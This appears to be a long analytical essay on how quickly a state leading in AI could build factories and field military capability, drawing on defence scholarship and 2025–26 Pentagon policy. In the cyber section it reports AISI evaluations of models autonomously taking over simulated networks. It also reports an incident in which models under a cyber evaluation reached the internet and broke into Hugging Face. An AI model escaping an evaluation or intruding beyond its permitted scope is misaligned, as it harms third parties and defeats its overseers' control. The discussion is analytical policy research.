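Ten doublings multiply an industry by 1,024, or roughly a thousand. At one doubling a year, this takes ten years. But manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more, and if robots become twice as easy to make, their numbers can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after somewhere between one and five doublings. Three is the rate for the economy as a whole, which gives the following schedule:

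| Doublings | Time for each | Years elapsed at the end | Size of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3.0 | 8 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 5.4 | 1,024 |

The thousandfold increase now takes about 5.4 years instead of ten, or about four if costs fell smoothly rather than in steps. This time depends heavily on the rate of learning. If the pace doubles after every doubling, the increase takes two years, and if it doubles only after every five, it takes 7.5. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it takes two years, every later step also takes twice as long, and the total rises from 5.4 years to almost 11.

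The first three doublings, during which industry grows only eightfold, take more than half of the time. Suppose self-copying factories start work in month 12 of the invented timeline, which is very early. By month 48 the leader would have eight times its original industry. That might be enough to make it secure without the faster growth that comes later. But some of the most worrying possibilities, such as sensors cheap enough to fill an ocean and expose nuclear submarines, may depend on later cost cuts.

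The schedule also assumes that robots spend all their time making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar observe that physical capital grows slowly today partly because only a small fraction of it is used to make more capital. If robot factories reinvested only a fifth of their output in growth, each doubling would take about five times as long, and the 5.4 years would become about 27.

Making weapons takes up factory capacity that could otherwise be used to build more factories. Suppose that a factory complex can either make 1,000 missiles a year or spend the year building a copy of itself. If it makes missiles from the start, the leader has 4,000 after four years. If the complex and its copies spend two years doubling and then all four make missiles for two years, the leader has 8,000, but it has none for the first two years. So the fastest way to a large arsenal leaves the leader exposed for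 longer. A leader that feared an attack would probably start making missiles sooner and accept a smaller arsenal later.

### Materials, energy and permits

Robots need metals, and rising demand could make metal prices soar. Davidson and Hadshar argue, however, that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people have used less, found substitutes or improved their mining. They see no reason for this to change just when robots surpass human workers, though they call it an important subject for further research.

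They are probably right about bulk metals, at least at first. By their count, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. A thousand times that number, or 100 million robots, would weigh 10 million tonnes at an assumed 100 kilograms each, less than one percent of the world's annual steel output. The factories and power plants behind the robots would weigh far more. Specialised materials, such as the rare-earth magnets in electric motors, are a greater worry, since a new mine can take more than a decade from exploration to production. Davidson has answered this kind of objection by pointing out that a long construction time doesn't limit the growth rate. If a mine takes three years to build and the number of robots doubles every year, the builders can start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This works only if they know where the ore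 is and start building before they need it. In the first years of a build-out, the leader would depend mostly on existing mines.

In Davidson and Hadshar's account, energy sets the final limit, but that limit is very distant. If robots used as little power as a human body, 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run 100 trillion of them. A nearer limit is the time a power source takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it. For solar panels, a common estimate is one to four years, depending on the type. An industry that drew all its power from new panels could not double faster than that. A first doubling in one or two years is compatible with this limit, but the faster doublings in the later rows of the table would require better panels or another source of power.

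Permits and other rules are easier to change than physical limits, and governments can waive them in an emergency. Davidson and Hadshar mostly leave such rules out of their estimate, which describes what would be possible if people did not obstruct it. They acknowledge that people may choose not to automate everything. They also point out that an ambitious factory can be built in less than a year, as Tesla's was in Shanghai.

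Construction times for American chip plants give a rough idea of how much time a government could save by removing regulations. *No Permits No Fabs*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for regulatory support at every level of US government to get fabs finished on time. *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*, a Tom's Hardware article that uses CSET's data, reports that the average American fab took about 675 days to build in the 1990s and 2000s and 918 days in the 2010s. If new rules account for the entire increase, removing them would save about eight months. That is a third of a two-year gap, but construction would still take about 675 days.

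The paper has no good answer to the objection about physical testing. Davidson and Hadshar themselves expect that some technologies may not advance faster until the industrial explosion has built the facilities for experiments. Their one-year estimate is for robots, whose factories can correct faults during production. A finished missile production line, by contrast, can sit idle if the missile fails its flight tests, as Dark Eagle did.

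### Who has the factories

AI multiplies the industry that a country already has, and the country with the best software may not have the most industry. If the United States is the leader and China the rival, the record of chip plants is discouraging for the leader. Tom's Hardware gives the number of fabs each country built:

| Decade | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 55 | 14 |
| 2000s | 43 | 75 |
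| 2010s | 22 | 95 |

In the 2010s China also built its fabs about eight months faster on average than the United States, in 675 days against 918. These figures stop in 2020, before large US subsidies for chip plants, and they count all fabs regardless of what they can make. China is still behind in the most advanced chips, which AI depends on most. But it has recently built 95 plants, so it has contractors, suppliers and engineers who know how to build more. TSMC's early trouble in Arizona suggests how much that experience matters.

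China's advantage extends beyond chip plants. The country installs far more industrial robots than the United States and makes far more small drones and merchant ships. These industries matter for a build-out because robots make other machines, drone factories can switch to military models fairly easily, and shipyards take many years to establish. Merchant ships and camera drones are not weapons, so this capacity does not translate directly into fielded military power, but China could start a build-out from a much larger base.

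Suppose the rival's industry in an important field, such as drones, is eight times as large as the leader's. The leader then needs three doublings to draw level, which takes three years at one doubling a year. If the rival can start doubling at the same pace before those three years are up, the leader doesn't catch up, even though it had the AI first. The same applies to the one-off gain from AI-directed labour. A tenfold rise in output would take the leader past the rival, unless the rival had AI good enough to double its own output.

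Allies could make up much of the difference. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were among the fastest builders of chip plants between 1990 and 2020, according to figures that TrendForce reports from the same research. Plants took an average of 584 days from groundbreaking to production in Japan, 620 in South Korea and 654 in Taiwan, compared with 736 in the United States. A coalition that combined American software with East Asian factories would build much faster than the United States alone, if its members agreed on what to build and who would control it.

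A rival with the larger industrial base also has more to gain from waiting. It can try to obtain AI that is good enough and then outbuild the leader, and it has less reason to fear the leader's factories than the model of preventive war assumes. The risk of preventive attack is greater if the leader already has both the software and the factories, or if the rival believes its industry will be useless without AI that it cannot get.

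## How quickly can armed forces absorb AI?

GAO's average of 132 months leaves out much of the time a force needs to train with a new weapon and change how it fights. Faster factories do little to shorten that time.

A state that leads in AI can start retraining and reorganising its forces before new weapons arrive. Suppose that a new kind of drone takes 24 months to produce in quantity, and that an army needs 36 months to retrain and reorganise around it. If the army starts in month 0, with simulators and a few prototypes, it is ready in month 36, rather than in month 60 if it waits for the drones. If the state needs only new software, the gap between its lead and fielded military power lasts as long as its forces take to absorb that software.

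### Money and reorganisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed *adoption-capacity theory* to explain why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others don't. According to a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), adoption depends mainly on how much money (*financial intensity*) and how much capacity for change (*organisational capital*) the innovation requires.

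Horowitz applies the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Technologies with a commercial market usually spread faster than purely military ones, which suggests that many countries will be able to get some form of AI. Reorganising a force around it is harder, especially if it changes what the force sees as its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

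Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it, but British admirals had built their careers on battleships and at first valued carrier aircraft almost entirely as spotters for them. The United States and Japan were less committed to the battleship, and they saw that a carrier could strike on its own. Even after everyone knew this, few navies could copy them. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. China's navy had been working on it for two decades when Horowitz wrote, and was only starting to become competent. A navy has to learn to run the ship, launch and recover its aircraft and coordinate with the rest of the fleet, and it can't buy that skill along with the ship. Most countries never tried. They bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers, and a rival might look for a similarly cheap answer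 to an AI-equipped force.

Nuclear weapons spread differently from carriers. They were enormously expensive, but Strategic Studies Quarterly reports that Horowitz classes the organisational barriers to adopting them as low, and even a crude bomb gave its owner great power. An air force that already flew bombers could drop one without changing how it fought. So if AI research produced a weapon that existing units could use much like their present ones, they might absorb it quickly. If the advantage came from a new way of fighting, the carrier would be the better comparison.

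A leading military can also have more old equipment and habits to give up. When Britain introduced the dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed all earlier ones, Germany was behind at first but then gained ground, partly because it had no large old fleet to convert or abandon. Horowitz sees a similar obstacle in the United States, where an air force dominated by fighter pilots was slow to invest in uncrewed aircraft. The US military also declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could autonomously take off from and land on an aircraft carrier.

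### How long electricity took

Unlike aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, AI has uses in almost everything a military does, so *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares it with electricity. Both are *general-purpose technologies*, which keep improving, spread to many uses, and depend on changes in the technologies and organisations around them. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which allowed a different factory layout. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

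Armed forces were also slow to adopt electricity. The French used searchlights against the Prussians during the siege of Paris in 1870. By 1914, more than forty years later, only about half of the British battlefleet had director firing, which let an officer at a central post fire all of a ship's guns with one electric trigger. Ding and Dafoe date the end of this transformation to the Second World War.

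Ding and Dafoe also argue that buying a general-purpose technology is not enough for a military to make full use of it, and that militaries able to draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology have an advantage. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit them fully. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. Their argument is a reply to the view, which Horowitz discusses as one possibility, that commercial AI will spread quickly and narrow the military gap between countries.

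Electricity is a single case, and AI will probably take far less than forty years to absorb. Electrification required generators, wiring and new machinery, whereas a software update can reach a million computers in days. AI could also do some of the work of adoption itself, such as rewriting old programs so that they can exchange data. But factories were slow to benefit from electricity partly because they had to reorganize their work, and a headquarters that gives every officer an AI assistant but keeps the same procedures might gain as little as the factory owner who only changed his engine.

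### What cheaper prediction leaves to people

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) take an economic approach, dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much. Good data and sound judgement become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier, just as demand for butter rises when bread becomes cheaper. If AI finds 500 possible launchers a day where analysts used to find 20, someone still has to decide which to attack and how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

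How far a military can automate a task therefore depends on the data and on how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

War tends to push tasks towards the lower right, because information is unreliable and the enemy wants to make it worse. An opponent who knows that an AI system recognises tanks can disguise them, feed it false data, or fight without tanks. A later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

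They were writing about machine learning that mostly classified things and made forecasts. Newer systems can draft a plan, criticise it and carry out many of its steps, so some work that looked like judgement in 2020 may no longer need a person. The shortage of data is harder to overcome. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. Its data came from KGB agents whose superiors rewarded them for filing reports, so they filed many false ones. A better algorithm would not have corrected the false reports, and the Soviets could not have tested it on past cases because the United States had never launched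 a surprise attack on them.

### From public release to the field

The clearest recent attempt to shorten these delays is the AI strategy adopted in January 2026 by the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In a memo setting out the strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the latest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). A model has to pass through several steps before the military can use it.

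*Access.* The military first needs the supplier's agreement. In February 2026, the Department of War announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, its platform for general-purpose AI (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). Fortune (2026) reported ChatGPT's addition at the end of August, more than six months later, although the product had been on public sale for years. This does not show that the 30-day target is impossible, because adding a supplier takes longer than updating a model.

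Hegseth also ordered the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses, and to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. This pressures developers that want to keep their own limits. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, the computer scientist Elbaum (2026) describes the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as complex. Better AI can't settle a disagreement between a government and its supplier over how the military may use the product.

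*Secure networks.* The department's version of Google's Gemini, the first model on the platform, is cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Elbaum reports that the Pentagon also has agreements to put leading models on classified networks cut off from the internet. An enemy may jam the connection between a ship or aircraft and any data centre. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army research scientist, points out that a model is useless there unless it can run on the hardware aboard. AI could help engineers shrink the model and prepare the security paperwork, but new computers still have to be manufactured and installed, and an official has to accept the risk of connecting them.

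Hegseth gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data. A Pentagon memo had already required such catalogues in May 2021, almost five years earlier. AI could clean and label the data quickly, but that doesn't help when an office doesn't want to share its data. Hegseth's remedy is to require any office that refuses to justify its refusal to a senior official within seven days.

Elbaum writes that military testing cannot keep pace with commercial updates, which may change a system's behaviour unexpectedly. He puts the interval between leading models at four to six months. If testing takes eight months, troops never have the current model. AI could run many of these tests, and Elbaum wants automatic checks that an update has not broken anything that used to work. But some requirements are law, and the monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that Hegseth created can waive only those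 that are not. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, discusses the 30-day rule alongside binding provisions in the defence authorisation act for 2026. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* lists teams to oversee and assess models among the AI provisions in the House and Senate committee versions of that act. Congress could relax such rules in an emergency, but it would first have to agree that an emergency existed.

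*Doctrine.* Doctrine is a military's shared understanding of how to fight. In the mid-19th century every European army could get railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, and Horowitz notes that the Prussians were the first to work out how to combine them. Hegseth has told each service chief and regional commander to appoint someone to develop AI and doctrine together. Simulation could greatly speed up this work, since AI can fight thousands of mock battles overnight, but the value of those battles depends on how well the programmers have guessed what the enemy will do.

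The Army sends some of its most academically able officers to learn machine learning. But according to Dotterrer, who was in the first group, these officers do worse in promotion than the Army as a whole, because they spend four years in the programme when they should be holding the posts that lead to promotion. The Army created a formal career track for AI officers in December 2025. AI tutors could teach the technical material faster, but officers also need years of experience in ordinary units, and only the Army can change whom it promotes.

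Commanders also have to trust the systems enough to use them. Scharre mentions 2003 incidents in which the Patriot, an automated air defence system, was involved in attacks on friendly forces. People would trust a reliable AI system sooner, but they would still need time to see that it is reliable. In his memo, Hegseth accepts more risk here, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

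### What 1.7 million users can do

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, shows how quickly a military can take up software that is easy to use. When the platform launched in December 2025, the department had only 80,000 AI users, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The platform passed one million users in two months and had 1.7 million by the end of August, in a workforce of three million. Michael said the starting figure was low because people had not known where to find such a tool or what the rules allowed, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026). Clearer rules and a single website apparently removed much of that obstacle within weeks.

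The figures are a weaker measure of how much these people rely on AI. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user, which is roughly two a week over the five months since the launch. Many people joined later, so their actual rate was higher, and some must use it constantly while others tried it once. The magazine also reported 870,000 sessions with AI agents, less than one per user.

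Most of this use appears to be office work. DefenseScoop describes the platform as a way to reduce drudgery and gives the example of a sergeant who uses it for contracts. The Department of War (2026) claims that users have cut the time for many tasks from months to days. If so, the platform could speed up procurement and maintenance, which would matter in a build-out. But these uses fall in the upper left of Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, among the tasks they expected machines to do well.

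The department's combat projects are at an earlier stage. Hegseth's strategy includes Swarm Forge, a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy set a six-month deadline for each project's first demonstration. Scharre said in October 2025 that AI accounted for roughly one percent of the Pentagon's budget, so the force as a whole had probably not yet reorganised around it.

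The older Project Maven has gone further. The Pentagon began it to analyse drone footage, and the Department of War now describes the Maven Smart System as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects in real time. Horowitz predicted in 2018 that Maven would be relatively easy to adopt, because faster video analysis helped the existing force without threatening any high-status job. A system that shifted missions from fighter pilots to drones would probably meet more resistance.

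### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine provides the best evidence that AI can change combat quickly. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, described the effect on small attack drones in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. Pilots steer these drones by video, and Russian jamming often cuts the signal just before the drone reaches its target. Operators told Joshi that an elite pilot might hit 70 to 75 percent of the time and an average one 15 to 20 percent. With AI that recognises the target and steers the last few hundred metres, the hit rate rises above 80 percent, and a new pilot needs about half an hour of training.

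At a hit rate of 15 to 20 percent, a unit uses five to seven drones for each hit, compared with 1.25 at 80 percent. The software therefore gives average pilots about as many extra hits as quadrupling drone production would. Joshi's figures come partly from companies that build these systems, and a hit doesn't always destroy the target. Even half that gain would be large for a small addition to an existing weapon.

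Adoption-capacity theory helps explain the speed. The addition is cheap, it leaves the drone and its mission unchanged, and its software reduces the training a unit needs. Ukraine also had a pressing reason to use it. Horowitz said in the same interview that the case for using autonomy to overcome jamming had been obvious for decades, but only a large war had brought it into wide use.

The enemy can also adapt by hiding vehicles, adding decoys or putting up physical barriers, and a recognition system trained on last season's targets may then do worse. Elbaum argues that fresh data from the theatre of war will matter more as the underlying models become similar. A force therefore has to keep updating its software, and a high hit rate may not last from one month to the next.

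Ukraine's success at sea also fits the theory, because the country had almost no navy and therefore few admirals with a stake in keeping traditional warships. Scharre credits explosive drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars with largely neutralising Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The fleet's damaged and sunken ships were worth hundreds of millions.

On land the transformation was far from complete. Scharre said in October 2025 that tens of thousands of drones were operating along the front, but people still controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not really cooperate. They had made individual attacks far more accurate, but they also seemed to be keeping the front lines static, because each side could see the other gathering troops for an assault.

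### Whether China would adopt faster

Horowitz worries that American companies will lead in AI while bureaucracy and budgeting slow the government's use of it. He suggests China might reach the same technology later but adopt it faster. Dotterrer cites a similar argument by Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute. China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to move a technique from a commercial firm through procurement into military use, then expand its use through further contracts and experiments in doctrine.

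This describes how Chinese institutions are supposed to work, which is weak evidence of how well units would fight. Goldfarb and Lindsay asked in 2020 whether the People's Liberation Army had the technical skill, flexibility and operational experience to make good use of AI. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and its long struggle to learn carrier operations suggests that central direction and plenty of money do not guarantee quick adoption. Hegseth claims in his memo that the United States has an advantage in combat data from two decades of operations, but much of that data comes from campaigns against insurgents and would be of limited help against China.

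A rival that expects to adopt AI faster than the leader has less reason to attack, as does a rival with more factories. The leader's generals may worry more in that case. Elbaum warns that competitors could copy a commercial model's abilities before the Pentagon finishes building them into its own systems.

### Months for a tool, years for a force

Some evidence for rapid adoption comes from software that made existing jobs easier. Training in Ukraine took half an hour, and the Pentagon gained a million users in two months. Carrier warfare, which required navies to create new jobs and reduce the importance of old ones, took much longer to adopt.

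Another weakness of the comparison with Ukraine is that Ukraine is at war, while the leader in the invented timeline is not at war with its rival. Scharre observes that militaries tend to be conservative partly because they don't know what works until they fight. Without combat to test their views, the leader's officers can disagree about swarms for years. Hegseth has told the Pentagon to treat obstacles as if it were at war, but its officers would still lack the evidence that combat provides.

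The best argument that armed forces could absorb AI quickly is that AI could make much of the retraining unnecessary. If drones fly themselves, an army doesn't have to train thousands of pilots. A country with a lead in AI could also form new units around autonomous weapons and leave the old force mostly as it was, much as Germany could build dreadnoughts without first dismantling a large old fleet. With AI far better than today's, this might happen much faster than the shift to swarm warfare, which Scharre expects to take several decades. The new units would still need weapons, realistic exercises and commanders willing to take responsibility for what the machines did.

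As a rough estimate, a military can absorb office tools in months. Additions to existing weapons also take months during a war, but perhaps a year or two in peacetime. A new way of fighting probably takes several years, even with excellent AI. The leader's power would then grow in small steps before larger ones, which leaves more room for a bargain.

An attack could itself speed up the leading state's adoption of AI. Its commanders would have combat data and a pressing reason to change, and its legislators would be more willing to waive rules that slow adoption. A rival that judged by the leading state's peacetime pace could badly underestimate how fast it would adopt AI during the war.

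## Which military advantages need no build-out?

A military can absorb simple AI tools in months, so the leader may become stronger well before its new weapons arrive. Five software-only routes, all of which use existing hardware, seem plausible:

| Route | Existing hardware it relies on | Likely time to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Data centres, and the target's own networks | Weeks to months |
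| Intelligence analysis | Satellites, listening posts, stored intercepts | Months |
| Planning and logistics | Headquarters computers, ships, trucks, depots | Months for routine staff work, years for new ways of running a campaign |
| Upgrades to weapons in service | Missiles, drones, radars | Months in wartime, a year or two in peacetime |
| Influence operations | Phones and social media | Days to weeks |

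The times are rough guesses that assume the software works and the institutional delays described in the last section don't get much worse.

There is a general reason to doubt that any of these routes could decide a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws on Ding and Dafoe for the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If that is right, better software makes an existing arsenal more effective but can't substitute for a larger one.

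### Cyber operations

AI can search software for flaws, combine several of them to break into a network, and work through the network until it controls the important machines. It can also find flaws in its owner's networks so that engineers can fix them. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects some of AI's earliest and largest effects to be in cyber, because everything in it is already digital. Developers can generate training data cheaply, for example by having AI systems attack and defend against each other, and can use the results at once. Only a few specialist units in a military need to adopt the new tools. Scharre told Rodriguez that he expects militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare, since logistics don't slow it as they do physical warfare.

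The best public evidence of what models can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first survey of the network to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises.

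A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. It also completed AISI's other simulated network, which includes industrial control systems, where the earlier version had failed. These tests are now too easy to distinguish the best models or to support reliable forecasts. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level, which is above High in the company's safety framework. That rating is the developer's judgement of how dangerous the model could be, and doesn't measure its usefulness to an army.

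AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks have no human defenders, lack much of the defensive software that real organisations run, and don't penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI also gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concludes that the model could take over small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but can't say how it would do against a well-defended network.

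A military network may also differ from the simulated one in having no internet connection, or in running old or custom-built equipment that the model has never encountered. The seven failed attempts in the simulation had no consequences, but a failed attack on a real headquarters could alert the defenders and end the operation. The test also ends once the attacker controls the network. An air force would need an enemy radar to stay off during the specific hour its aircraft flew past, and a score on the test is weak evidence that an attacker could keep it off at the right time.

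CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation got onto the internet, combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws, and broke into Hugging Face, a popular online community for AI developers. So models can break into real organisations as well as simulated ones, but a public website is a much easier target than a missile command.

### Could a cyberattack be a wonder weapon?

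In a 2025 paper for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work on defence, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd warned that artificial general intelligence might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". Mitre explained the idea to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). His example was a "splendid first cyber strike", in which an AI system exploits flaws in an enemy's defences so well that the enemy cannot launch a cyberattack in return. He also asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

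In Mitre's example, the victim loses its ability to retaliate by cyberattack but keeps its missiles. Amadori and colleagues, who cite the RAND paper, list the much stronger possibility of cyberwarfare that completely disables "retaliatory capabilities". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, but classify it as "subnuclear" because the victim's nuclear deterrent would survive. The next section covers whether an attacker could disrupt nuclear command itself.

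Even the narrow version requires near-perfect success. Suppose the rival could retaliate from any of 20 separate networks, and the leader has a 95 percent chance of disabling each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent per network, it is still only 82 percent. However, the attempts might not be independent. If all 20 networks run the same software, a single flaw could give the leader access to all of them, though the rival could end that access with one repair.

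The leader would also have to launch this strike without rehearsing it on the real target. It can practise on a copy of the rival's network, but the copy will be wrong wherever the leader's intelligence is wrong or out of date. A trial on the real network might reveal to the rival the flaw that the attack depends on. By contrast, a military can test a new missile many times on a range before using it in war.

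Access doesn't last, either. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, write that cyber weapons work well only once, or until the victims learn of the flaw and fix it. AI could weaken this limit by finding new flaws as fast as the rival repairs old ones. Lohn's list of common claims about cyber conflict includes both that cyber capabilities are transitory and that attackers can rapidly regenerate them. Better AI supports the second claim, but the rival will also have AI, though not the best, and can use it to look for flaws in software that it knows better than outsiders do.

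When cyberattacks work, their effects usually wear off. Lohn reports that many scholars consider the effects of past attacks small and reversible, and that Russia made only limited use of cyberattacks in its invasion of Ukraine. Those attacks predate today's AI, so future ones could do more, but the victim can still restore its data from backups, replace computers, or fall back on radios and paper. An army that is ready to advance can gain a great deal from two days of enemy confusion, and *Tipping the Scales (2025)* describes AI making cyberattacks far more effective in support of an invasion. During the gap, however, the leader can exploit that confusion only with the forces it already had, so cyberattacks help it most if its military was strong to begin with.

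*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it made military capability leap very quickly or all at once. Scores on AISI's tests have risen very quickly, but military capability may not, for the reasons just given. Mitre himself told the senators that, historically, adopting a new technology has mattered more than inventing it first. A cyberattack that blinds some of a rival's forces for hours or days seems plausible within the next few years, but there is little evidence that software alone could permanently disarm a major power.

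### Reading what is already collected

Intelligence agencies collect far more data than their analysts can study. Better AI could compare years of satellite images, intercepted messages and shipping records, and find patterns that no one had time to look for. The analysts work in a few central agencies and already use computers, so the tools could reach most of them within months.

Pruet and colleagues distinguish two kinds of secret that AI might uncover without a spy or a leak. *Social secrets* are facts about people, such as what a cabinet decided about a war plan, and AI might infer them from how officials and soldiers behave. *Technological secrets* are facts about the physical world that a clever enough person could discover independently. For example, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before other researchers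 described it openly. A leader's AI might likewise work out a rival's weapon design from physics alone. It might also find a way to break a cipher, which would let the leader read messages it had stored years earlier, though a practical method may not exist.

AI can't analyse satellite images that haven't been taken. If a satellite passes over a missile launcher every twelve hours and the launcher moves every three, instant analysis reveals where the launcher is for at most three hours after each pass. For at least nine hours, the leading country doesn't know where it is, however good its software is. Closing that gap requires a build-out of more satellites. Finding submarines depends on sensors in much the same way.

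The rival can also feed the leader false information. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that a military could add flaws to its genuine radio signals to make them look fake, so that the enemy could never collect clean examples. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won*, a RAND study predicts that AI systems called "fog of war machines" will coordinate swarms of decoys and make the battlefield more confusing, even for a side with excellent sensors. A military would have to build the decoys, but altering a signal takes only software, and the rival might manage it with AI well behind the leader's.

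Knowing when the AI is right is another problem. Scharre gave Rodriguez the example of a system that reports a 70 percent chance of attack. The system might give reasons, but those may not be the ones that produced the number. Like the Soviet VRYAN system, it would also be hard to test.

### Planning and logistics

AI could draw up a campaign plan in hours instead of weeks and revise it whenever a bridge fell or a convoy was late. The software would run on headquarters computers, and the plan would use the trucks, ships and fuel the military already had.

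The gains in logistics could be large, but they are limited. Suppose each supply ship in a fleet takes 30 days for a round trip, including 10 days waiting in port. If better scheduling cuts the wait to 4 days, the fleet can make 25 percent more trips. Eliminating the wait would allow 50 percent more, which is the most scheduling can add because each trip still takes 20 days of sailing. Any further gain requires more or faster ships.

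Better planning could also produce sudden gains. Pruet and colleagues describe "traps", moves that look attractive but whose harm appears only several decisions later. For instance, an army might move its fuel depots forward to speed up supply, without seeing that the enemy could reach them in five moves. A planner who improves from reliably thinking three moves ahead to four would still fall into this trap, but one who can reliably think five ahead would avoid it and could set it for others.

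This reasoning comes from settings like chess, where the rules are fixed and every piece is visible. In a war, commanders don't know all the enemy's options, and vehicles break down. The value of looking further ahead falls quickly when every step is uncertain. Goldfarb and Lindsay make a similar point about automating decisions with sparse data. And a deeper plan helps only if a commander accepts it and units can carry it out.

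### Upgrades to weapons in service

Ukraine's AI-guided attack drones are the clearest example of improving existing weapons with software, and similar upgrades could improve missiles and air defences. If a country has 1,000 missiles and an upgrade raises their hit rate from 30 to 60 percent, they hit 600 targets instead of 300, as many as 2,000 of the old missiles would. But the country still has only 1,000 to fire, and at 50 a day it runs out in 20 days with or without the upgrade. Missiles that already hit 80 percent of the time have little room to improve.

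Coordination may offer a larger advantage. Scharre points out that 10,000 drones that each find a target on their own are very different from 10,000 that cooperate, attacking from several directions at once and adapting to what the enemy does. He thinks the most dramatic change would be in command and control rather than in the drones. In principle, then, a country that leads in AI could turn a collection of drones into a swarm by changing the software.

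The drones need radios that can withstand jamming and computers powerful enough to run the software. Modern drones may have both and could receive an update in hours. An older missile sealed in its launch canister may have to go back to a depot for a new processor, which takes chips, technicians and time. The leader also has to check that the upgrade hasn't made the weapon worse, and for some weapons that means test-firing a few. Upgrading software can therefore require some build-out. It works best for a military that already has many recent, connected weapons.

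### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to change what people in another country believe or do. AI could write messages in any language, tailor them to individual readers, and keep adjusting them based on what worked. The target country's own phones and social media would deliver them, and a small team could start within days. Some experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that authoritarian governments would manipulate information on a large scale to drive a population to war.

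During the gap, the leader would more likely want to discourage the rival's population from supporting a war than to encourage it. It might run a campaign to persuade people that its lead is exaggerated or that an attack would fail. If the campaign delayed the rival's decision on whether to attack by six months, the leader would have six more months to arm.

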